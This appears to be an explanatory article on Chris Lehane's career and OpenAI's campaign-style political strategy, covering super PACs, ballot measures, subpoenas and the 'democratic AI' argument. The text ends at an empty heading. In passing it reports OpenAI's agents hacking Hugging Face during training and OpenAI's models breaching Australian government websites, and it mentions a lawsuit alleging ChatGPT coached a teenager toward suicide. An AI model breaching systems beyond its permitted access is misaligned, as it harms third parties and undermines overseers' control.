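# Chris Lehane and OpenAI's political strategy since 2024

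## Lehane's career and his appointment at OpenAI

Chris Lehane (born 1967) is an American lawyer and political consultant who has run OpenAI's dealings with governments since August 2024. He is chief global affairs officer at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and his department handles public policy, lobbying and government relations. His work ranges from AI bills in state legislatures to the supply of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. He previously spent three decades campaigning for Democrats, the home-rental company Airbnb and the cryptocurrency industry.

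In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky drew on interviews with 18 people and concluded that Lehane has as much influence as anyone in shaping the rules for AI. Her sources largely agreed that he is ruthless and effective, but disagreed about whether that is good for the public.

### The White House and the consultancy

Lehane studied at Amherst College and Harvard Law School and worked on Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign in Maine. He was special assistant counsel to the president from 1995 to 1997, according to the Computer History Museum's *Christopher Lehane*. He was on a small crisis team that prepared the White House's answers to reporters, Congress and investigators as inquiries into the Clintons multiplied.

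In 1995 Lehane compiled a 332-page file, "The communication stream of conspiracy commerce", on what he took to be a media conspiracy against the Clintons. He wrote only about two and a half pages of it; the rest was newspaper and internet clippings. Lapowsky credits him with coining the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy", which most people associate with Hillary Clinton. The phrase traces back to this memo, though only the word "conspiracy" appears in the memo's title. In 1996 Newsweek nicknamed Lehane and his colleague Mark Fabiani the "Masters of Disaster".

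Lehane was Al Gore's press secretary in the 2000 presidential race. He was already known for opposition research, which means gathering facts about an opponent's record, motives and backers to use against them publicly. Karl Rove, George W. Bush's chief strategist, later ranked him among the Democrats' best at it. In 2004, when Lehane was working for Wesley Clark against Howard Dean in the Democratic primaries, the New York Times called him a master of the "political dark arts".

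He and Fabiani had opened a crisis consultancy in 2001. Its clients included Goldman Sachs, the National Hockey League and the utility Southern California Edison. Fortune (2015) lists the climate activist Tom Steyer, Lyft and AT&T among Lehane's later clients. Some of his work was for companies resisting regulation, but in 2010 he was a lead strategist in the campaign that beat an oil-industry attempt to overturn California's climate law.

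### What he teaches about fighting back

In 2012 Lehane, Fabiani and the film-maker Bill Guttentag published *Masters of Disaster: The Ten Commandments of Damage Control*. Lehane and Guttentag taught a course on the same material at Stanford's business school. Its premise, they told Stanford GSB (2012), was that crisis is now constant, and that anyone who fails to fight back effectively will lose the brand, the reputation or the election.

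Most of the ten rules are about candour. The excerpt in Throughline Group's *The Ten Commandments Of Damage Control* (2013) begins with full disclosure, on the ground that everything will come out anyway and gradual revelations do the lasting damage. Later rules call for admitting what you do not know and getting small details right. The seventh commandment, "Respond With Overwhelming Force", which Lapowsky cites as a sign of Lehane's bare-knuckle style, is milder than its title. It advises identifying the groups that matter, finding a simple message and repeating it. *A Fortune book spoiler* (VanderMey, 2014) gives the examples of forming a commission, opening an internal review or bringing in a respected expert.

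The combative advice is in the last two rules. "No Swiftboating" takes its name from Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, a group that attacked John Kerry's war record during the 2004 presidential race. Kerry at first refused to reply, and Lehane and Guttentag say he fell from two points ahead to three behind before he did. They therefore advise exposing a self-interested attacker's agenda without delay. "They Dissemble, You Destroy" goes further, advising readers to go hard after opponents who misrepresent them and to damage those opponents' reputations while protecting their own. Both rules have limits. There should be no "civilian casualties", and the accuser must have the opposition "dead to rights".

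Lehane was less guarded in a talk at Amherst College that Lapowsky quotes. He said that when you face opposition, it is "incumbent on you" to make the other side's agenda public, and that critics should not take their shots "without having to pay some type of price". When his interviewer summarized this as fighting back and making it hurt, Lehane agreed that this was exactly right. He had defined the price, at a minimum, as public exposure of who the critics are and how they stand to benefit. Still, the book's tenth rule requires a misrepresentation before a counter-attack, while the Amherst version requires only that critics have motives of their own, as almost everyone in politics does.

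### Airbnb and Proposition F

In August 2015, Airbnb announced the appointment of Lehane, who had already advised the company part-time, as head of global policy and public affairs. The immediate problem was Proposition F, a ballot measure that San Francisco residents would vote on that November. City law at the time let residents rent out their homes for up to 90 days a year while they were away and without limit while they were there.

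According to Ballotpedia's *City of San Francisco Initiative to Restrict Short-Term Rentals, Proposition F*, the measure would have capped all short-term rentals at 75 days, required quarterly reports from hosts and banned short-term rentals of in-law units (small second dwellings within a property). It would also have allowed anyone living within 100 feet to sue, and exposed rental websites to fines of $250 to $1,000 a day for each illegal listing. Its supporters, a coalition of hotel workers' unions, tenant groups and some property owners, argued that short-term rentals took scarce homes off the market.

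Nicole Derse, whose firm 50+1 Strategies was the lead consultant against the measure, described the campaign in Campaigns & Elections' *How Airbnb Became A Mobilizing Tool In A Tech-Powered Victory*. Early polling showed the two sides almost level. It also showed that most voters supported home-sharing and wanted it regulated, so a plain defence of Airbnb was unlikely to work. The consultants made middle-class hosts the face of the campaign and called the measure "too extreme", concentrating on the reporting rules and the neighbours' right to sue. Television advertisements began in the last week of August and featured a creepy neighbour peering through binoculars. The campaign also sent sixteen pieces of mail to each of about 100,000 households and ran a separate operation in Cantonese and Mandarin.

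Airbnb had more than 130,000 users in the city and could reach them by email, by post and through its own platform. Organisers asked hosts to vote, volunteer and hold house parties. The day after the vote, Lehane told CNNMoney (2015) that Airbnb had spent $5.6 million of the $8.5 million it put in on organising and communicating directly with hosts and guests.

San Francisco rejected the measure by 22,403 votes. Ballotpedia gives the count and the final sums that the campaigns reported to the city's Ethics Commission:

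| | Against Proposition F | For Proposition F |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $9,013,690 | $1,132,007 |
| Spent | $9,064,180 | $1,138,567 |
| Votes | 111,348 (55.59%) | 88,945 (44.41%) |
| Spending per vote | about $81 | about $13 |

Money and an effective line of attack on a loosely drafted measure probably did at least as much as the hosts to defeat it. Derse reports that 81 per cent of the hosts in the campaign's outreach pool and 70 per cent of the guests it contacted voted, compared with citywide turnout of around 45 per cent. But hosts had income at stake, and many would have voted anyway. The measure's opponents, who won by 11 points, were two points behind in July polls and 16 ahead by mid-September, a few weeks after the television campaign began and well before the door-knocking finished.

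Airbnb preferred to present the campaign as a popular movement. In a statement carried by Fortune (2015), the company thanked 138,000 community members who had knocked on 285,000 doors. Lehane put the number of volunteers at 1,000, and Airbnb did not disclose how many paid staff worked alongside them. He also named "the hotel industry" as the enemy. Two hotel trade associations gave the other side $74,000 between them, about 6.5 per cent of what it raised. The hotel workers' union, Unite Here, gave $430,000 through its funds. Lehane was following his own advice to tell the public who is behind the opposition and why, but the donations support his charge only in small part.

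Lehane did not win the campaign alone. Derse lists him as senior adviser and Patrick Hannan as campaign manager, and Lehane took up his full-time post only as the advertisements were going on air. His more distinctive contribution was to use the result as an implicit warning to other cities. He announced a plan for 100 home-sharing clubs, which he described to reporters, according to VentureBeat, as "of the people, for the people, and by the people". Airbnb would give them money, training and tools to fight unwelcome local rules. He said the company's four million American hosts and renters were unlikely to support candidates who opposed home-sharing, and he compared their number with the 5.1 million members of the National Rifle Association, the gun lobby.

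### Fairshake and Katie Porter

Lehane left Airbnb in 2022 for Haun Ventures, a crypto investment firm. He then helped set up Fairshake, a crypto-industry super PAC, and in July 2024 he joined the board of Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. According to Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* (2024), crypto super PACs had raised more than $102 million by May 2024, about $54 million of it directly from companies, mainly Coinbase and Ripple Labs.

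Fairshake's best-known target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running in the March 2024 primary for an open California Senate seat. The industry reportedly saw her as a likely ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, its sharpest critic in Congress. In California all candidates run in one primary and the top two advance to the general election, so keeping Porter out of the top two would end her campaign.

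The attack began in mid-February with a video about Porter's fundraising. In a statement reported in CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024), Fairshake accused her of taking money from big banks, drug companies and oil companies despite her claims. Her campaign answered that billionaires and corporate interests were trying to rig the primary with misinformation. By 28 February, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Fairshake had spent over $6 million and was aiming social media ads at cryptocurrency owners, who tend to be young. Porter needed young voters. Fairshake spent $10,044,813 in total, all of it to oppose her, according to records compiled by Follow the Crypto. Google took down one of the ads for breaking its ad policies.

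Porter came third with about 15 per cent of the vote, roughly half the share of each of the two candidates who advanced. Fortune (2024) reported that she blamed an "onslaught of billionaires" and that a spokesperson for one of the crypto super PACs thanked her for the credit. The gap was so wide that she may well have lost even without Fairshake's ten million dollars. Whether the money decided the race hardly mattered for the industry's purposes, as long as other politicians believed it had.

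According to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles*, a former Coinbase employee told the New Yorker's Charles Duhigg that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto and was about hitting politicians "where they are most sensitive", their re-election. Fairshake's opening attack on Porter fits that description. It concerned her donors, although Fairshake drew most of its own money from companies and rich investors.

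In San Francisco, Lehane had the support of hosts with a visible stake in the outcome. Fairshake needed far fewer supporters because its threat came from its money. Lehane still values mass support, though. He told Duhigg that unions and parties are strong because they can organise and turn out large numbers of voters, and that internet platforms have more users than either.

Lehane's role in the campaign against Porter is less clear than his role in Fairshake. Lapowsky, summarising Duhigg, calls him the architect of the crypto industry's 2024 campaign against its critics, and Coinbase's chief operating officer, Emilie Choi, told Lapowsky that crypto had been "on the brink of extinction" in the US until he helped. Neither statement shows that he wrote any particular advertisement, and by the time the advertisements ran he was also moving to OpenAI. Fairshake was later the model for Leading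 the Future, the pro-AI super PAC launched in August 2025.

### The move to OpenAI

Lehane had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, years earlier, when Altman ran Y Combinator, the start-up programme from which Airbnb had emerged. Lehane lectured founders in the programme a couple of times on policy and communications. By his own account in *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election* (Albergotti, 2024), he contacted Altman a few times with unsolicited advice after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He recalled telling Altman that, like a long-shot presidential candidate who suddenly wins the nomination, Altman would be famous overnight but not well known, and would need to show people his values.

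The relationship became closer in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. Lehane helped him through it as a consultant. He joined the company in early 2024 as vice president of public works, and by August he was vice president of global policy. The New York Times reported the promotion on 30 August 2024, and a Reuters story carried by NDTV added that he was on the executive team.

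He replaced Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official and Meta executive whose approach differed from his. After ChatGPT's release, she led what Lapowsky calls a charm offensive, explaining the technology to policymakers and getting them to listen to OpenAI as a constructive participant. She sat behind Altman in May 2023 when he suggested to the Senate that the government license developers of large language models. A former Biden official remembered her as "a straight shooter" who cared about AI safety, though he had never dealt directly with Lehane and so could not compare them.

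One anonymous former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI moved Makanju into a less prominent role against her will. That employee is the only source for the claim, and OpenAI declined to comment on personnel.

OpenAI's harder line cannot be dated precisely to the day Lehane took charge of policy. The company says it opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, before he officially took over, though he had been on the staff for some months by then. That October, Lehane was still praising Altman's Senate testimony as a "character reveal".

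Some employees learned about his past only that month, when the New Yorker published Duhigg's profile. The same former employee remembered thinking, "Why are we employing this guy?" A friend and former colleague of Lehane's told Lapowsky that he is no "soulless fixer" and takes on a fight only after deciding that it matters to him and fits his values. When Albergotti asked Lehane whether he had liked the profile, he answered *res ipsa loquitur*, a legal phrase meaning "the thing speaks for itself".

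### A growing department

Lehane has since become chief global affairs officer and has hired former senior government officials. OpenAI's spokesperson credits him with pushing to recruit Aaron Chatterji, chief economist at the Commerce Department under Biden, as the company's chief economist. Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California governor Gavin Newsom, a friend of Lehane's, became vice president of global policy, the title Lehane held in 2024.

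Other hiring has followed the legislation. Congress could settle the rules for the whole country through preemption, a federal law's overriding of state laws on the same subject, but it has struggled to pass technology laws at all while the states press ahead. According to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, Lehane's department has taken on three people for state work:

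- Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, for the Northeast. She came from Amazon.
- Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House, for the Southeast. He came from Meta.
- Thomas MacLellan, who has spent more than twenty years in cyber and public policy, for state cyber defence.

Growth abroad has been less smooth. Sanghyun Lee, who ran policy and government relations from Australia to India, was leaving after six months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026). He was leaving as regulators in the region increased their scrutiny and OpenAI apologised for its models' breach of Australian government websites. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to the new post of senior counselor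 for national security modernization. It announced the appointment under its global affairs heading, but described him as working with senior leadership generally.

Lehane also temporarily ran OpenAI's communications team for most of 2026, after Hannah Wong, the chief communications officer, left in January. While he held both jobs, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during training in July, and critics complained that OpenAI was not open enough about its operations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, reports that the company offered Hazelbaker the communications post in the spring, and that she refused it then but accepted in November.

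Hazelbaker's title is chief corporate affairs officer, and her start date is in early December. She reports to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*, so Lehane will not oversee communications. The change ends his interim role and leaves him with policy and government relations. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, still described him as the company's policy chief on 2 November, the day before OpenAI announced the hire.

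## Campaign methods at OpenAI

Most companies lobby when they want something from a government. Their representatives meet officials, testify and suggest wording for bills, addressing a fairly small number of people already in office. A campaign-style strategy influences those people indirectly, by changing the political consequences of disagreeing with the company. It uses election spending, ballot measures that bypass the legislature, public pressure on named opponents, and polling to find a message that most voters will accept. OpenAI also lobbies in the ordinary way, but Lehane's critics say he has brought the methods of Airbnb and Fairshake to the company.

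He does the polling and messaging openly. On 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections, Politico published his memo "2028: The AI Election". Stanciuc reports that he wants presidential candidates to offer voters a "compelling third path". He rejects both developing AI "without speed limits" and handing control of it to "a self-appointed elite". In his own polling, 66 per cent of voters supported continued AI development and 24 per cent wanted a pause. The 66 per cent included 53 per cent who also wanted stronger safeguards and about 13 per cent who did not ask for them. The memo follows the logic of the Proposition F campaign, which was to find out what most voters already wanted and adopt that position.

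The memo carries Lehane's name. His part in three rougher episodes is harder to establish.

### Leading the Future and its money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a $100 million network to support AI-friendly candidates of both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). It has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and a non-profit arm called Build American AI. Two political operatives, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run it.

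The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS found that its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission. Nearly all of that came from four gifts of $12.5 million each, from Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Smaller gifts to the network's two party arms bring the disclosed total to about $51 million.

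| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Funding at launch, August 2025 | Announcement |
| $125 million | Whole network, second half of 2025 | The network's own claim |
| About $51 million | The three super PACs, 2025 | Federal filings |
| $140 million | Whole network, to March 2026 | The network's own claim |
| $75.5 million | Main committee only, to 31 March 2026 | Federal filings |

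Build American AI probably accounts for part of the gap, because non-profits of its kind don't have to disclose their donors. The network also seems to have counted pledges as money raised. It said it took in $15 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Benzinga summary of CNBC's reporting, but the main committee's filings show that it received about $25 million in those three months. Almost all of that came from Andreessen and Horowitz. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) records their gifts. The network had therefore probably already included at least $10 million of the money in the $125 million.

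The Brockmans' second gift may have been in it too. Leading the Future had said that the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first half only, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Andreessen and Horowitz have therefore given $50 million between them and the Brockmans $25 million. (Brockman's $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump, is a separate matter.)

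Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on federal filings, does not list OpenAI among the main committee's top donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI among the firms and individuals that gave over $180 million to industry super PACs and "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors. But that total also includes money from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which supports the opposing network. OpenAI denies giving anything to a super PAC.

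Some of Leading the Future's spending is also hard to trace. The super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The network's first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly and lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. He was running for an open congressional seat in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future declared its opposition early and loudly, and Bores told Lapowsky that it was so open about this "to try to scare anyone else from taking action".

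The network's advertisements accused Bores of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations". Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company that sells to ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. He says he left because of its ICE contract. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir. Like Fairshake's attack on Katie Porter, the charge drew on what Democratic primary voters dislike and had little to do with the industry's reason for opposing the candidate.

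Unlike Porter, Bores had the support of an AI super PAC. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, slightly below the sum of those figures. Either total was unusually large for one House primary.

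Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. The result is hard to credit to Leading the Future, since nearly twice as much AI money supported Bores as opposed him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an obvious ally. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

If the aim was to frighten other politicians, it worked less well than Fairshake had. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that about 100 Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter asking party leaders to refuse the network's money. By late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Sledge attributes their caution to public hostility to AI. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on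 South Carolina's Senate race, but their candidate, the Republican Darline Graham, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, had predicted trouble in January. He told NOTUS that everyone has a view on AI, so "you can't just hope to co-opt a complacent public on it". Carson was not neutral, and most Republicans backed by either network lost in November, but his explanation is good. Few voters in 2024 had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, so Fairshake could attack a candidate over something else without its own money becoming the main issue, which Leading the Future could not do.

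### Lehane's part in the network

Lehane was one of a group that advised on creating the Leading the Future network, including its party arms and Build American AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that he gave advice when consulted during the super PAC's creation in 2025, but that he "has no current involvement".

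Accounts differ on how much Lehane did and when he stopped. The technology publication The Information, which Lapowsky cites, reported that he "provides informal advice" to the super PAC. Transformer adds that people in AI policy circles think he picked Vlasto to co-lead it, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, and Transformer names nobody with direct knowledge. If the claim is true, though, it matters more than any early advice, because Leading the Future says that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make its decisions.

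Lehane describes his role as small. He told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way" and wanted the network to be an "independent outside thing". He told WP Intelligence that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics".

These accounts can all be true if the informal advice had tapered off by spring 2026. The advice would not have been improper in itself, since the ban on coordination concerns candidates. But it weakens OpenAI's claim that the network was a private matter for the Brockmans, because the man advising both Brockman and the network's founders ran OpenAI's political department.

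### The staff revolt

OpenAI's researchers had disagreed with its policy team before. In September 2024 some of them signed an open letter supporting SB 1047, the California safety bill that the company opposed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that they could. A former employee told Lapowsky that the policy team had been "like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported", and that Lehane's growing influence was part of the reason some safety-minded colleagues left. OpenAI declined to discuss individuals and said that it relies on technical staff to form its policy positions.

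In spring 2026, employees raised concerns with the global affairs team about Leading the Future and some of OpenAI's own policy actions. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, according to one employee who spoke to Transformer.

OpenAI answered on 1 June. Kwon gave staff a preview that day, as Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reports. The statement, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), made several firm commitments and denials:

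- OpenAI had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, had no employee-funded political committee, and would be open about any change.
- It did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations".
- No outside political group spoke for the company.
- Groups advocating on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should avoid astroturfing, which means passing off paid advocacy as grassroots opinion.

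Several employees were pleased with the post. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said that staff could now show it to congressional aides. But the post did not mention Lehane. It said that employees who donate to political organisations or advise them do so in a personal capacity, which would cover his advice to the network without disclosing it.

A month earlier, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, had given Transformer a different account. He wrote in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, which funds his group.

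Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI. Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, whose money could have reached Build American AI through Leading the Future without a direct donation. That would reconcile most of the parties' statements but would not explain the phrase "corporate funders". Outsiders cannot check because Build American AI does not have to name its donors.

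Days after OpenAI condemned astroturfing in its statement, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous sock-puppet accounts on X. The watchdog group The Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed the accounts.

The network also moved closer to OpenAI on policy. Build American AI endorsed an Illinois safety bill, SB 315, shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, whose sponsor it was spending millions to defeat. Transformer reads this as a possible sign of OpenAI's influence, but the evidence is weak. The Illinois bill had already passed and New York's governor had already signed a much-rewritten RAISE Act, so the groups gave up little by endorsing them.

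Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become a distraction. He said he had been thinking about "how to turn the ship on it" and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced the decision publicly, and the New York Times did not report it until 30 September.

In July a group of employees pooled more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created to counter Leading the Future. That was less than 1 per cent of what the Brockmans had given. The Guardrails Alliance later said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused Brockman's reversal. The complaints made in May could have influenced him, but the July donations came too late to have done so. His concession was also narrow. He regretted the effect on colleagues, and had said in a May interview that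 he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending, but he did not disown its aims.

### The child-safety ballot measures

Californians can put a proposed law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures, and if two conflicting measures pass, the one with more votes prevails. A company facing an unwelcome measure can therefore file a milder one as well as campaign against the original.

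In the autumn of 2025, Common Sense Media, an advocacy group focused on children and technology, proposed a ballot measure on AI and child safety. Months later, OpenAI introduced a competing, less extensive measure. Critics cited by Lapowsky saw it as an attempt to bury both sides in a costly and confusing fight to reach the ballot, and Common Sense called it a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo". The two then combined their proposals. The joint measure would require AI companies to use age assurance (methods of estimating or checking a user's age) and adopt other protections for children.

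OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that Lehane led the decision to introduce the competing measure and that urgency about protecting children drove it. She called the joint text the strongest youth AI safety measure in the country and "exactly what we set out to achieve". If a joint text was the goal, the rival filing was a bargaining move from the beginning. Common Sense had to choose between agreeing to a shared text and fighting an expensive contest against a very rich opponent, and OpenAI got to help write rules that would bind it. Airbnb, by contrast, had to fight a measure in San Francisco that its opponents had already written.

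The result could still be good for children. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense, told Lapowsky that Lehane "truly cares about kids and families" and understands that lives are at stake. Steyer is a sympathetic source, since he has known Lehane for years and his brother Tom employed Lehane as a strategist. But he would not withdraw the earlier criticism, saying, "We said what we said. Period." Several other child-safety and civil-society groups publicly opposed the joint measure.

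### Subpoenas to non-profits

The subpoenas arose from OpenAI's plan, announced in December 2024, to restructure as a for-profit company. Several non-profits objected, including Encode, a small AI safety group that filed a brief opposing the plan in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, an estranged co-founder. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed leaders of several of these groups.

A sheriff's deputy delivered an OpenAI subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. It demanded all documents about his communications with Musk, including any concerning SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Calvin wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was trying to intimidate advocates of a bill that would bind it, and called this "the most stressful period of my professional life". He also posted a screenshot of Lehane's statement that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53", and said he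 had laughed out loud when he read it.

OpenAI says that its legal team, not Lehane, is in charge of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which parties demand evidence. Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". There is something to this. Encode had intervened on Musk's side of a case, and a defendant might reasonably ask whether Musk was paying for the help. Calvin denies that he was. Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk has donated in the past. (The institute has also funded the publisher of Transformer, where Lapowsky's article appeared.)

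Kwon's answer is a weaker explanation for the questions about SB 53. A state safety bill has no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI could restructure, but communications about it would help anyone who wanted to portray the bill's supporters as Musk's agents. Calvin's suspicion about OpenAI's motive is reasonable here, though it does not show who chose the wording.

### How much was Lehane's decision

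OpenAI attributes the rival ballot measure to Lehane, and he wrote the 2028 memo. The company acknowledges that he was consulted on Leading the Future, so he contributed to its design, but that does not make him the person who chose Bores as a target or approved the advertisements. The claims that he continued to give informal advice and that he chose Vlasto come from reports without named witnesses, as does the account of the May meeting.

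The only evidence connecting Lehane to the subpoenas is their resemblance to a tactic he recommended at Amherst, finding out who is behind a critic. A friend and former colleague imitated his attitude for Lapowsky by vowing to sue "every nonprofit that's being funded by a competing billionaire", but was describing Lehane's temperament rather than reporting an order.

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI's lawyers asked for videos, eulogies and guest lists from Raine's memorial service. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, drew the same inference about Lehane, calling many of the company's questions opposition research and pointing to Lehane's background in it. OpenAI says Lehane has no part in its legal strategy in the case, and Edelson concedes he has no evidence that Lehane was involved in the requests.

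## Democratic AI, data centres and energy

Lehane's main argument for government support of the AI industry concerns China. When Albergotti asked him in October 2024 what the next president would face on AI, he answered that it all came down to "whether democratic AI is going to prevail over autocratic AI". He uses "democratic AI" to mean AI built under US and allied leadership and meant to carry democratic values, and "autocratic AI" to mean its Chinese-led rival.

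The argument has five steps:

1. AI will carry the values of whoever leads in it.
2. Other countries will have to build on either American or Chinese systems.
3. Leading in AI takes compute.
4. Compute takes more electricity than any one company can supply.
5. The government should therefore help to build the infrastructure.

### Whose values AI carries

Lehane implied the first step more than he argued for it. He drew an analogy with Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference where the Allies designed the post-war monetary system around the US dollar. In his account, the dollar was meant to help spread "small d" democratic values around the world. He admitted the comparison was "a little bit strained at the technological level".

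The dollar analogy is politically strained too. Dictatorships have used the dollar as readily as democracies have, and Saudi Arabia has sold oil for dollars for decades without becoming a democracy. The dollar system did give Washington leverage, because the US government can cut a bank or a whole country off from dollar payments. So the analogy supports the claim that a country gains power when others build on its technology, but gives little support to the claim that they also adopt its values.

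Better evidence comes from how developers make AI models, since they choose the training text and decide what a model should refuse to discuss. China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models commonly avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A country that used these models in its schools would import some of that censorship.

An American model, though, reflects the choices of a company rather than an electorate. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* accepts that the United States should lead in AI, but asks whether that leadership will answer to democratic institutions or rest with "a few private actors". OpenAI (2026) partly responds to this concern in the public policy agenda it issued on 3 June under the company's name, without Lehane's signature. The agenda's first principle is to resist AI's potential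 to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". However, OpenAI is itself one of those private actors, and voters cannot enforce its promise.

### Choosing between America and China

Lehane described the world to Albergotti as a set of circles with the United States at the centre, followed by its Five Eyes intelligence partners, then NATO and friendly countries in Asia. Beyond them are what he called "swing states", in parts of Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere, which would have to align with either the US or China. The next administration's task, in his account, would be to get as many of them as possible to build on democratic AI.

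OpenAI put this idea into three documents in 2025. Lehane wrote the foreword to its economic blueprint of 13 January, which warned that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects and would go to Chinese-backed ones if the US failed to attract it. He also signed the company's submission of 13 March to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Besides asking for preemption, the submission proposed sorting countries into tiers for chip exports, with those committed to democratic AI at the top and China at the bottom. It called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that America's closest partners bar Chinese-made models.

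The third document, published in the company's name on 7 May, announced OpenAI for Countries. Under this programme, OpenAI helps governments build data centres in their own countries and offers their citizens a localised ChatGPT. In return, the partner countries invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The former British chancellor George Osborne later became head of the programme.

The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that allows no political parties. Two weeks after launching the programme, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42 and several American and Japanese firms. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of Stargate's original funders. The choice was awkward because OpenAI had just said that democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to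 amass control.

OpenAI replied that it had worked with the US government on the deal and that the Emirates would also invest in American data centres. Lehane's own argument is a stronger defence. He had counted parts of the Middle East among the swing states, so in his view a country qualifies by building on American systems, whatever its form of government. This is a coherent strategy for competing with China, but "democratic" then describes the supplier, and people living under the customer government get no protection unless the contract provides it.

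Chinese open-weight models weaken the second step of the argument, which assumes that countries must pick a side. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. A government could retrain a Chinese model and run it on American chips without depending on either country's AI companies. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that China censors. If retraining can remove a developer's values from a model, the first step is weaker too.

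OpenAI responded by releasing its own open-weight models in August 2025, and Altman said he wanted the world to build on an open American stack based on democratic values. The release makes sense as competition, but OpenAI is also conceding that many countries will adapt whatever good model is free, and may switch suppliers when a better one appears.

### Fifty gigawatts

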